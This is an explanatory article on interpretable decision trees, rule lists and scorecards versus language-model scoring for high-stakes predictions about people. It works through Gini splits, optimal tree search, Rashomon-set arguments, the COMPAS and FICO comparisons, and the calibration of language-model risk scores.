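# Interpretable trees and rules versus language-model scoring for high-stakes predictions about people

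## Trees, rules, scorecards and language-model scores

Lenders, employers and investors base many decisions on predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay, an applicant will do the job well, or a founder's company will succeed. Statistical models have long supplied some of these predictions, and some of these models are readable, meaning that a person can follow the whole decision rule from inputs to output. A newer option is language-model scoring, in which the decision-maker gives the person's record to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) and uses the number or label it returns as the prediction. Researchers hold roughly three views on which to use. Some want a readable model wherever the stakes are high, some would let the language model do the scoring, and some would have a language model handle the text and a readable rule make the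 prediction.

A hypothetical applicant wants to borrow $12,000. Debt payments take up 45% of her income, she has missed no payments in the past year, and she has held her job for two years. One lender uses a short decision tree, a sequence of yes/no tests on the inputs that ends in a prediction. The tree tests whether her debt-to-income ratio is above 40%, which it is, and then whether she missed a payment in the past year, which she did not. These answers put her in a group with 20 past borrowers, 5 of whom defaulted, so her predicted probability of repayment is 75%. The lender can see everything that produced this number. A clerk can check both tests by hand, see that her job did not affect the prediction, and work out that a single missed payment would have put her in a group where 7 in 10 defaulted.

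Another lender pastes the same record into a language model and asks for a probability of repayment. The model returns 0.82 and, if asked, a paragraph about her steady job and clean payment record. The paragraph may be right about what drove the number, but it is more output from the model, not the calculation itself, which used billions of numerical weights. To learn how a missed payment would have changed her score, the lender has to edit the record and run the model again.

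### How a tree picks its tests

The tree came from past loans. Suppose the lender has 100 of them, of which 20 ended in default. The learning procedure searches for the yes/no test that best separates defaulters from repayers, and a common yardstick for "best" is Gini impurity. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to the tree software in a popular Python library, gives the formula for a group of cases as

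H = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the group in class k. A group with only one kind of outcome has impurity 0, and an even mix of two outcomes has 0.5. For the 100 loans, H = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.320.

Splitting on a high debt-to-income ratio gives two groups:

| Group | Loans | Defaults | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All loans | 100 | 20 | 0.320 |
| High debt-to-income | 30 | 12 | 0.480 |
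| The rest | 70 | 8 | 0.202 |

The procedure weights each group's impurity by its size, so 30/100 of 0.480 plus 70/100 of 0.202 gives 0.286. The smaller group is more mixed than the whole, but the larger one is so much purer that the split lowers the overall impurity. If 12 of 50 renters and 8 of 50 owners defaulted, splitting on home ownership would only lower it to 0.317. The procedure repeats this calculation for every column and every cut-off, keeps the split with the lowest result, and then starts again inside each new group. Among the 30 high-debt loans, suppose 10 borrowers had missed a payment and 7 of those defaulted, against 5 of the other 20. Splitting on missed payments lowers the impurity within the group from 0.480 to 0.390, and this becomes the tree's second test. Growth stops at a depth or a minimum group size that the developer sets. The predicted probability in each final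 group, or leaf, is the share of past loans there that defaulted.

This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each step and never revises earlier ones, so it cannot guarantee the best tree overall. Small changes in the data can also produce a completely different tree, according to scikit-learn. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate the loss from greedy search on a small textbook dataset. A standard greedy method grew a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of new cases correctly. GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the tree with the lowest total of error plus a penalty for each leaf, found one with 9 leaves that classified 73.2% correctly. This is one example, chosen to make the gap visible, but it shows that a poor result from a greedy tree may reflect the search method rather than the limits of small trees.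 Searches like GOSDT's take longer than greedy ones. In 2021, they could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no inputs in about ten minutes.

### Rule lists, scorecards and additive models

A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements in which the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. The lender's tree is equivalent to this rule list: if debt-to-income is 40% or less, the default risk is 11%; otherwise, if the borrower missed a payment, it is 70%; otherwise, it is 25%. Any tree can be rewritten as a rule list with one rule per leaf.

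A scorecard is a list of conditions, each worth a number of points. The user adds up the points and compares the total with a threshold. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens patients for sleep apnoea. Being 60 or older adds 4 points, high blood pressure adds 4, a body mass index of at least 30 adds 2, an index of at least 40 adds another 2, and being female subtracts 6. Anyone who scores above 1 goes for testing. A 64-year-old woman with high blood pressure and an index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she goes for testing. Without high blood pressure, she would score 0 and would not go. Some scorecards come with a table that converts points into probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that credit scoring is one of the main uses of scorecards.

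Developers have often built scorecards by fitting a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) and rounding the weights to whole numbers. Rounding can discard a lot of information. If two inputs have weights near 5 and 6 and a dozen others have weights near 0.3, the dozen all round to zero, even if together they matter to the prediction. Newer methods search directly for the best small whole-number weights, so here too the quality of the search affects how well a readable model appears to perform.

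Additive models loosen the scorecard. Each input gets its own curve in place of a few points, and the prediction comes from the sum:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each f is the curve for one input, and g is a fixed conversion that, for yes/no outcomes, links the sum to a probability. A reader can plot each curve to see, for example, how risk rises with debt. When every curve is a staircase with a few whole-number steps, the model is a scorecard. A plain additive model cannot express interactions between inputs. In the lender's tree, a missed payment counts only when debt is high, and no sum of separate curves reproduces that exactly. Some versions therefore add terms for chosen pairs of inputs, and a reader can inspect each term as a heat map.

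### Where readability ends

These forms are readable only when they are small enough. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) takes a strict test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A model passes if a person could take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Small trees pass, and *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) gives trees of depth two and three as examples that a user can still grasp. Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a linear model with very many inputs fails, even though its form is simple.

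A random forest is far from interpretable. It grows hundreds of trees on random variations of the data and averages their predictions or takes a vote. Gradient boosting also uses many small trees, but fits each one to the errors of those before it and adds up their outputs. Anyone can read one of the trees, but following a single prediction from 500 trees of depth six would mean working through up to 3,000 tests and then combining 500 numbers. Even that would explain only the prediction for one applicant, not the whole model. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (2022) classes forests and boosting with deep learning as "black-box" models.

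Papers often call such models interpretable, either because the parts are trees or because a chart of input importances accompanies the results. The word also has several legitimate meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods it tests into those a person can simulate in full, those that can be broken into understandable parts, and those whose learning procedure is transparent. Single trees belong to the first group. Explainable boosting machines belong to the second because, although they use boosting, each small tree uses only one input or one pair, so the hundreds of trees add up to one curve per input and one heat map per pair. Such a model is readable in the sense used here if it has eight curves, but it is hard to see how one with eighty curves and a stack of heat maps could be.

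### Ways to get a score from a language model

Zero-shot scoring takes the least work and uses no past cases. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, turned each row of a table into text, added a multiple-choice question about the outcome, and took the score from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. This works only if the provider exposes those probabilities. Otherwise the user has to ask the model to write out a number, as the second lender did.

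A user can also put past cases with known outcomes into the prompt. Most users include only a handful, but Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, an entire labelled table and all the rows to predict in one message. Only small tables fit. They estimate that 100,000 rows of 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but the model could accept only about a million.

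To fine-tune a model, the developer writes past cases out as text and adjusts the model's weights until its answers match the known outcomes. In a related approach, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers and is rewarded during training when the answer is correct. *TabXLLM* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to prediction from tables, including loan, home-equity and bank data. If the reward depends only on the answer, the training does not ensure that the written reasoning produced that answer.

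"A language model's score" can come from a system that has seen none of the lender's loans or from one that has seen all of them, and we can infer little about one from results for the other. Even zero-shot scores may draw on more than general knowledge when the test data are public. Garnelo and Czarnecki hid every example of one class from the model, so it could not learn the missing label from the prompt. On two famous datasets it still supplied the original labels almost perfectly, which means it had memorised them.

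### Measuring the predictions

Suppose the first lender flags all 30 high-debt loans as likely defaults. Twelve of the flags are right (true positives), 18 are wrong (false positives), and the lender misses 8 defaults (false negatives). scikit-learn defines the standard measures as follows:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 12/30 = 0.40

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 12/20 = 0.60

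F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall) = 0.43

F0.5 combines precision and recall, giving more weight to precision. If the lender flags only the 10 high-debt borrowers who also missed a payment, precision rises to 0.70, recall falls to 0.35, and F0.5 rises to 0.58. The more familiar F1, which weights precision and recall equally, falls from 0.48 to 0.47. The choice of measure therefore determines which policy looks better. F0.5 suits an investor who can back only a few companies and wants those choices to be right.

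The base rate is the share of all cases in which the predicted outcome happens, here 20%. Precision depends heavily on it. The wide flag catches 60% of defaulters and wrongly flags 22.5% of repayers. If only 2% of borrowers defaulted, a flag with the same rates would have a precision of about 5%.

Other measures evaluate the scores without fixing a cut-off. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The lender's three-leaf tree reaches 0.72 on its own 100 loans, but testing a tree on the loans used to build it tends to overstate its performance. A fair test uses loans that the learning procedure never saw. AUC does not change with the base rate as precision does, so a model can have a respectable AUC and very poor precision when the outcome is rare.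 Average precision is more sensitive to this problem. It is the average of the precision at each step as the cut-off is lowered, weighted by the gain in recall. Random guessing would score the base rate, which is 0.20 here, and the tree scores 0.425.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about a quarter of applicants with a predicted risk of 25% should default. A model can rank applicants well and still be poorly calibrated, because halving every predicted risk doesn't change the ranking or the AUC. Ren and colleagues found poor calibration in language models that are now a couple of years old. Across 31 datasets, GPT-4o-mini had a median AUC of 0.72, but on a typical dataset its probabilities were off by an average of about 0.24, and on many tasks they were consistently too high or consistently too low. This is a serious fault for a lender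 who sets interest rates from the predicted risk, but a tolerable one for a lender who only needs to pick the safest hundred applicants.

### SHAP and other explanations after the fact

SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging the effect of adding each one, over every possible order. With no inputs known, the invented applicant's predicted default risk is the overall 20%. Knowing only her debt ratio raises it to 40%. Knowing only that she missed no payments lowers it to 15.5%, the average of the two leaves she could then be in, weighted by the number of past loans on each branch. Knowing both gives 25%. Her high debt therefore adds 20 points if it is added first and 9.5 if second, an average of 14.75. Her clean record subtracts 4.5 points if it is added first and 15 if second, an average of 9.75. The two contributions sum to the 5-point rise from 20% to 25%.

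The arithmetic is right, but unlike the tree, it doesn't show that missed payments count only when debt is high. SHAP is a post-hoc explanation, which means it explains a prediction using something other than the model's own rule. Rudin and colleagues observe that a sparse tree doesn't need one, since the tree already shows which inputs it uses and how. For a boosted model of 500 trees, SHAP or a similar method may be the only explanation available.

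A language model's stated reasons are also post-hoc, and they are less well grounded because no formula ties them to the score. Garnelo and Czarnecki had Claude state the rule it was using on 20 toy problems with two inputs each. On four of them, its predictions largely fitted the data, but the stated rule implied a different boundary. A faithful explanation, one that names what drove the prediction, would match the predictions.

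### What readability costs

Surveys commonly draw accuracy against readability as a downward slope, with rules and small trees at the readable end and neural networks at the accurate end. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) include such a picture in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, with the caveat that simple models are competitive on simple problems. Whether this trade-off exists for loans, careers or hiring has to be measured. The performance lost by requiring readability is the gap between the best readable model and the best model of any kind, using the same data and the same measure, on cases neither model has seen.

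Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, put this formally. Let H be all the models under consideration, H_I the readable ones among them, and R* the lowest error rate that any model in a set could achieve. Because H_I is part of H,

R*(H_I) − R*(H) ≥ 0

In principle, then, requiring a model to be readable can lower the best achievable accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. In practice, a learning procedure chooses a model from a set using a limited number of past cases, and the chosen model's error has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set, and estimation error is how much worse the chosen model does. Restricting the set can't reduce approximation error, but it often reduces estimation error because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit accidents in the data. With a few hundred past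 loans, a scorecard may well predict better than a boosted model on new applicants, while with a few million the boosted model may do better. People who report a trade-off between readability and accuracy and people who report none can therefore both be right about their own data.

Measuring the gap takes some care at the readable end. Billa and colleagues ran seven readable methods on 79 yes/no prediction problems and found no stable ranking among them, nor any reliable way to tell beforehand which would win. A study that sets one greedy tree against a carefully tuned boosted model will therefore tend to overstate the cost. (Rudin and colleagues expect the true figure to be small for most structured data, meaning data already held as named columns, partly because many different models usually come close to the best one, a collection known as the Rashomon set.)

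The accuracy lost by requiring a readable model is the gap between the best readable model and the best model of any kind. When a language model does worse than gradient boosting, the gap between them doesn't measure this loss, because neither is readable. Suppose that on some set of loans a boosted model has an AUC of 0.80, the best scorecard 0.79 and a language model 0.70. The loss from requiring readability is 0.01, and the language model's shortfall of 0.10 is unrelated to it. If the language model had instead reached 0.84, it would be the best model of any kind and the loss would be 0.05, provided that it used the same columns as the scorecard. If it had also used a letter from each applicant, the 0.05 would combine the loss from requiring readability with the value of the letters.

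## The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models rather than add explanations to black boxes, meaning models that are too complicated to follow or that their owners keep secret. She expected readable models to lose little or no accuracy when the data are structured and the columns mean something to people in the field.

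### Rudin's argument

Rudin argued that people usually assume a trade-off between accuracy and readability and seldom measure it. Her example was a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that placed types of model along a downward curve. The chart had no data behind it and no scale on either axis. Measured comparisons can also mislead if they compare a modern neural network with CART, a greedy tree algorithm from 1984. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no gain, which gives authors a reason to tune their own method carefully and competing methods poorly.

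Rudin's view came partly from a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Predictions improved more after engineers read the models and spotted faults in the data, and the team rebuilt the inputs. Restricting a model can't raise the best accuracy achievable on fixed data, but readability improved predictions here by helping the team correct the data.

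Rudin objects that if a post-hoc explanation matched the black box on every case, it could replace the black box. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases. This argument holds for explanations that are simplified copies of a model, but it is weaker for SHAP, which isn't designed to copy the model and which Rudin would call a summary of its predictions.

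An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misstate how the model produced them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a formula that uses race can produce similar scores to one that doesn't. Outsiders couldn't inspect COMPAS to see whether it used race, because its developer keeps it secret.

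Rudin also argued that errors are easier to find in a readable model. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. Design flaws can also be hard to see. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to do that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. On a scorecard, a judge could see that this factor was missing, though it takes experiments to establish whether people do catch such errors.

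Cynthia Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version of her proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. She conceded that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, that many organisations have no one trained to build them, and that companies selling predictions could lose their profits. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but she was drawing on her own projects in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

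### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's explanation for the missing trade-off rests on the Rashomon set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

where F is a class of models, L is the error on the data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best tree of depth seven gets 20% of past loans wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree of that depth that gets 21% or fewer wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

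A large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models. Suppose that F includes a smaller class of simple models, and that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance r, meaning that the two give similar predictions. A ball of radius r around any model in the set then contains a simple model. If 50 of these balls fit inside the set without overlapping, they contain at least 50 different simple models, all of them accurate because they lie in the Rashomon set.

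Semenova and her co-authors prove this, but under conditions that may not hold. The simple models have to be spread throughout the larger class, because a large Rashomon set can miss them if they are all clustered in one part of it. The measure of error also has to be smooth, so that a small change in a model can't cause a large jump in error. They say that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and data used in practice. They also prove that a search among simple models will come close to the best complex one if at least one simple model is nearly the best on the whole population. Nobody has data on the whole population, so that condition can't be checked in advance.

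The paper also gives an artificial example in which the simple models are a random sample of the larger class. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 will almost certainly include a good one. In practice, the ratio of good models to all models is far smaller. On 38 public datasets, the researchers estimated this ratio for trees of depth seven, and the ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷ percent. A random sample of any practical size would miss the good models. The argument therefore depends on simple models being well spread through the class.

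In the experiments, wherever the ratio was large, five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, performed within about five percentage points of one another. Rudin and colleagues drew a rule of thumb from this in their 2021 survey. If several different algorithms perform alike on a dataset, a simple and accurate model is more likely to exist. The rule is only a rough guide, because on some datasets the algorithms performed alike even though the measured ratio was small. Five percentage points is also too wide a margin for a lender with a million loans to call two models equally good, since one could get 50,000 more loans wrong than the other.

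### What noise adds

Many outcomes in people's lives are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records can end up differently because one keeps her job and repays, while the other loses his and defaults. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this randomness is a reason to expect simple models to do well.

Take a model that is wrong about 10% of cases, and flip 20% of the outcomes at random. The model is now wrong about 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26% of them. The variance of its error, p(1 − p), has risen from 0.09 to 0.19, so the error measured on a sample has become a less reliable guide to the error on new cases. For models in the Rashomon set, the paper bounds the difference between the two:

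true error − measured error ≤ (2/3n) log(N/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(N/δ))

In this bound, n is the number of cases, σ² is the largest variance among the good models, N is the number of good models, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. More noise raises σ² and loosens the bound. An analyst who checks models on held-out cases will then find that the complex ones have fitted noise in the data, and will move to a simpler class. A larger share of the models in that class is good, so it is more likely that an even simpler model will also be good.

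The paper supports some of these steps with proofs and others with experiments. It proves that several kinds of noise raise the variance and that, under assumptions about leaf quality and the presence of uninformative inputs, shallower trees have larger Rashomon ratios. But a looser upper limit on the gap doesn't prove that the gap itself has grown, so the evidence for that step is experimental. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the tree depth that performed best on held-out data fell. On 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average as they flipped more of the outcomes, up to a quarter. They say the link between noise and large Rashomon sets has mostly experimental support.

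The argument should weaken as the number of cases, n, grows, because both terms in the formula shrink. The penalty for complexity then gets smaller, and noise gives a scorecard less of an advantage.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, states the claim more narrowly than she did in 2018. She limits it to problems where outcomes are noisy and simple model classes can approximate complex ones well. That includes predicting loan defaults but excludes image recognition, where the outcome isn't noisy because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. She accepts that very complex networks perform best at image recognition.

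It is harder to imitate a black box with a simple model than to replace it with one. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, point out that a model's own outputs contain no noise. They are the exact results of a complicated function, so a simple copy cannot reproduce them all. A simple model of the real outcomes only has to predict them about as well as the black box does, and it can do so in a different way.

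### Finding the best small tree

Even if a good small tree exists, someone has to find it. Rudin's approach is to search for the tree that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the accuracy the user would give up to remove one leaf. Let λ be 0.01, and take the lender's 100 past loans again. A tree with a single leaf predicts that everyone repays and gets the 20 defaulters wrong, so it costs 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21. The lender's three-leaf tree makes 8 + 3 + 5 = 16 errors if each leaf predicts its more common outcome, and costs 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19.

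A greedy search can miss this tree. Splitting on debt alone still leaves 20 errors, because most borrowers in both groups repaid, and the extra leaf raises the penalized error to 0.22. A search that required an immediate gain in accuracy would stop before making this split. A search using Gini impurity would continue, because the split produces purer groups, but it is still greedy and can miss better trees in other cases.

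Checking every possible tree would take far too long. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes how the fastest exact methods avoid this with branch and bound. For each group of cases, the search keeps an upper and a lower limit on the best subtree's penalized error, which is the share of all cases it misclassifies plus λ for each leaf. Turning the group into a single leaf gives the upper limit. Any split creates at least two leaves, so its penalized error is at least 2λ. If λ is 0.01 and a single leaf would misclassify one of the 100 loans, the leaf's penalized error is 0.02. No split can do better, so the search doesn't split that group.

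The same limits can eliminate whole families of trees. Suppose the search has already found the tree with a loss of 0.19. If the loss must be at least 0.11 on the renters' side and at least 0.09 on the owners' side, every tree that starts with home ownership has a loss of at least 0.20, so the search can discard them all without building any. It also stores the result for each group it has solved and reuses it, since high-debt borrowers who missed a payment form the same group whichever test comes first.

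Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by one to two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some datasets. In their own experiments, greedy splits hurt accuracy near the top of a tree but did almost no harm near the leaves. Their method, SPLIT, therefore searches the upper levels thoroughly and fills in the rest greedily at first. They report that it runs over 100 times faster than exact methods with a negligible loss in performance.

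Searches for near-optimal trees still have limits. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders*, a September 2026 paper, compares several tree methods on accuracy and number of leaves. It gives each near-optimal search up to an hour and allows trees no deeper than five levels. Those searches also need numerical inputs cut into ranges beforehand, and a poor choice of ranges can reduce accuracy. CART and the paper's new method can work with the original numbers.

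### COMPAS and the FICO challenge

Two comparisons from the 2010s did much to make the case for readable models. In one, an algorithm called CORELS searched for the best short rule list on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, using the same kind of objective with a penalty for each rule. It took under a minute and produced this:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
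- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Florida data. Anyone can also see that the first rule uses sex, and can object to that use.

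COMPAS, however, is a weak stand-in for the best complex model. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would be readable if the company published it. The result shows that a court could replace a secret score with a public one with no apparent loss of accuracy, but it is weak evidence about whether readable models are less accurate than complex ones. Other recidivism studies that Rudin cites are more relevant. They compared standard machine-learning methods with readable ones and found them about equally accurate.

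The FICO challenge of 2018 was a better test. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, released data on home-equity borrowers with 23 columns of credit history, and asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead. It groups related columns into small scores, such as one for past delinquency, and combines them in a final score. It won the competition's FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues later reported these averages over ten test sets:

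| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.722 | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.801 |
| Readable two-layer additive model | 0.738 | 0.806 |

Results varied by about 0.02 or 0.03 from one test set to another, so the readable model's lead is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that it performed worse. Simpler models also came close. An additive model with 11 inputs reached an accuracy of 0.723 and an AUC of 0.790. GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven leaves that was about 72% accurate. Such a tree compares better on accuracy than on AUC, because seven leaves give at most seven different scores and many applicants tie.

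The models reached similar results by different routes, as the Rashomon argument would predict. When the researchers scrambled the column containing an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, the boosted trees' error measure rose by 18% and the two-layer model's by only 1%. (Models like these can also disagree about individual applicants, a problem known as predictive multiplicity.)

FICO's data suited readable models in some ways. The outside estimate is already a risk score, so part of the prediction had been done before any of these models was trained. The borrowers were also unusual, defaulting far more often than an ordinary lender's would. Results on this one dataset can't show how scorecards perform on current credit benchmarks.

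In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate models generally have to be complex. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), replied that one of his scorecards had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm and that Breiman confused the limits of CART with the limits of trees in general.

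### Objections

One objection is that readable models do lag behind black boxes on some tasks, and Rudin agrees that this happens with images and language. Rudin and colleagues also allow black boxes where a model is always right, where nobody needs a reason, or where there is no practical way to build a readable model. The disagreement is over how often a gap appears in tabular data about people. Some of the 38 datasets that Semenova, Rudin and Parr studied had small Rashomon sets and large differences between algorithms. Rudin replies that such cases are uncommon, and that researchers have had to compile special collections of hard datasets to find them. But most of the evidence described here comes from her own group and its collaborators, who have chosen and tuned the readable models with unusual skill. A lender with less expertise may see a larger gap. Her milder proposal seems right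 partly because it would make each organisation measure its own gap.

A readable model also needs meaningful columns. Mumuni and Mumuni give the example of a linear model whose inputs are single pixels. Its formula is simple, but the weight on one pixel explains nothing. A founder's career history or an applicant's letter poses a similar problem, because someone has to turn the text into columns first. Rudin answers that building good columns is part of the job, as it was in New York. This is reasonable advice, but the Rashomon argument can't support it. The argument concerns models that use the same inputs, so it can't be used to judge how much information was lost when someone reduced a letter to six columns.

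*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) raises a different objection. It models a regulator overseeing a lender whose aims differ somewhat from the regulator's own. For example, the lender might care less about differences in approval between groups. The regulator can't take in the whole of a complex model, so it can either allow only models simple enough to inspect in full, or allow complex models and set conditions on a simple description of them. The first option removes the conflict of aims but gives up accuracy. The paper proves that this option is better only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe simply than the difference between what the two sides want.

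They then tested the policies on credit-bureau data, using boosted trees trained on more than 500 inputs and over 200,000 borrowers. Without restrictions, the lender would approve non-minority applicants at a rate 4.5 percentage points higher than minority applicants. Requiring a simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. Allowing a complex model but placing a condition on its general-purpose description reduced the gap to 0.9 points. When the description focused on the inputs most related to group differences, the gap fell almost to zero, and the predictions remained good.

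This is a serious challenge to a blanket rule, because the complex model did better on both accuracy and equal treatment. It is weaker evidence about readable models in general, because the simple model was a linear regression on a few key variables. Rudin's complaint about Breiman, that plain linear models poorly represent the range of models a person can read, applies here too. An optimised scorecard or an additive model might have closed much of the gap, but the study did not test either.

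The regulator in this model also has a different goal from a rejected applicant. A regulator can use a description that captures differences between groups to check whether approvals are fair on average, but the same description may be wrong about why the lender turned down one person. Blattner and colleagues find that even for the regulator, the simple model can be the better choice if the lender's aims are far from the regulator's or the description can't reveal the difference between them.

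## The case for letting a language model score people

Lenders, employers and investors receive much of their information as text, such as a letter explaining a missed payment, a résumé or a founder's description of her company. A scorecard can use only the details someone has converted into variables, but a language model can work from the whole text.

The text carries predictive information. In *A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success*, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) trained a model on 20,172 profiles from Crunchbase, a database of startups. The model used each company's description of itself along with structured data, such as its age and number of founders. The descriptions accounted for a significant part of the model's predictive power. Because the model learned from thousands of known outcomes, the result doesn't show that a general-purpose language model can extract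 the same information without such training.

A language model also starts with knowledge that a scorecard has to learn from past cases. For a scorecard to reflect that nurses have steadier incomes than wedding photographers, the lender needs enough of both among its past borrowers. A language model's training text already contains that fact many times over. This matters most when there are few past cases, as with an investor who has backed 30 companies and has too few outcomes to fit a reliable model.

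Advocates also point out that institutions already rely on human judgment they can't inspect. A loan officer may not know why she trusted one applicant and not another, so her employer evaluates her by how her loans perform. The employer could evaluate a language model the same way and test it more thoroughly, because a model can score thousands of old applications in a day and rescore any of them with one line changed. But this requires known outcomes, which a lender could also use to fit a scorecard. The case for a language model is strongest when few outcomes are known, but its scores are also hardest to check then.

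### How a model produces a score

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, built a software package called folktexts that turns rows of US census data into prompts. Each prompt names the population, lists facts about one person in short sentences, and ends with a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person's income is above or below $50,000. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The package takes the probabilities of the two answer letters and computes

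score = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose a lender asks about the invented loan applicant, with A for "will repay" and B for "will default". If the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the repayment score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Models tend to favour an option because of its position, so the package repeats the question with the options swapped and averages the two scores.

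The second lender instead asked the model to write out a probability. That number is part of the model's text and can differ from how likely the model is to write a particular answer letter. For example, a model can be 99% likely to answer "A" and still write 0.75 when asked for a probability.

To measure calibration, Cruz and colleagues sorted people into ten bands by score. In each band they compared the average score with the share of people who had the outcome, and then averaged the gaps, giving larger bands more weight. If 200 applicants score about 0.95 and 150 of them repay, the gap in that band is 0.20. Low error isn't enough by itself, because a lender who gave every applicant the base rate would have none and couldn't tell any two applicants apart. These were some of the results on the income question:

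| Model | Calibration error, answer letters | Calibration error, stated number | AUC, answer letters | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

A logistic regression trained on 1.5 million people had a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUC of 0.79, and boosted trees had 0.00 and 0.90. The language models had seen none of these labelled cases, but most still ranked people better than the logistic regression. But they consistently ranked people worse when the question was whether someone had changed address.

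The three models in the table are instruction-tuned, which means their developers trained them further to follow requests. Models without this training gave answer-letter scores bunched around 0.5. Instruction tuning moved the scores towards 0 and 1, even when the facts in the prompt left the outcome very uncertain. This may be because it rewards a model for committing to the best answer, which suits quiz questions but not loan decisions, where the outcome is uncertain. Asking for a number reduced the overconfidence in most cases, though it usually lowered AUC slightly. Ren and colleagues also used answer probabilities when they found GPT-4o-mini poorly calibrated, so asking for a number might have improved calibration there too.

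A user who knows some past outcomes can also correct the scores. If only 75% of past applicants who scored about 0.95 repaid, the lender can treat 0.95 as 0.75. A single correction for everyone can still leave errors for particular groups. Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income, though most other models had no gap that large. The best-calibrated model also changed from task to task, so Cruz and colleagues expect that users will always need at least a little outcome data.

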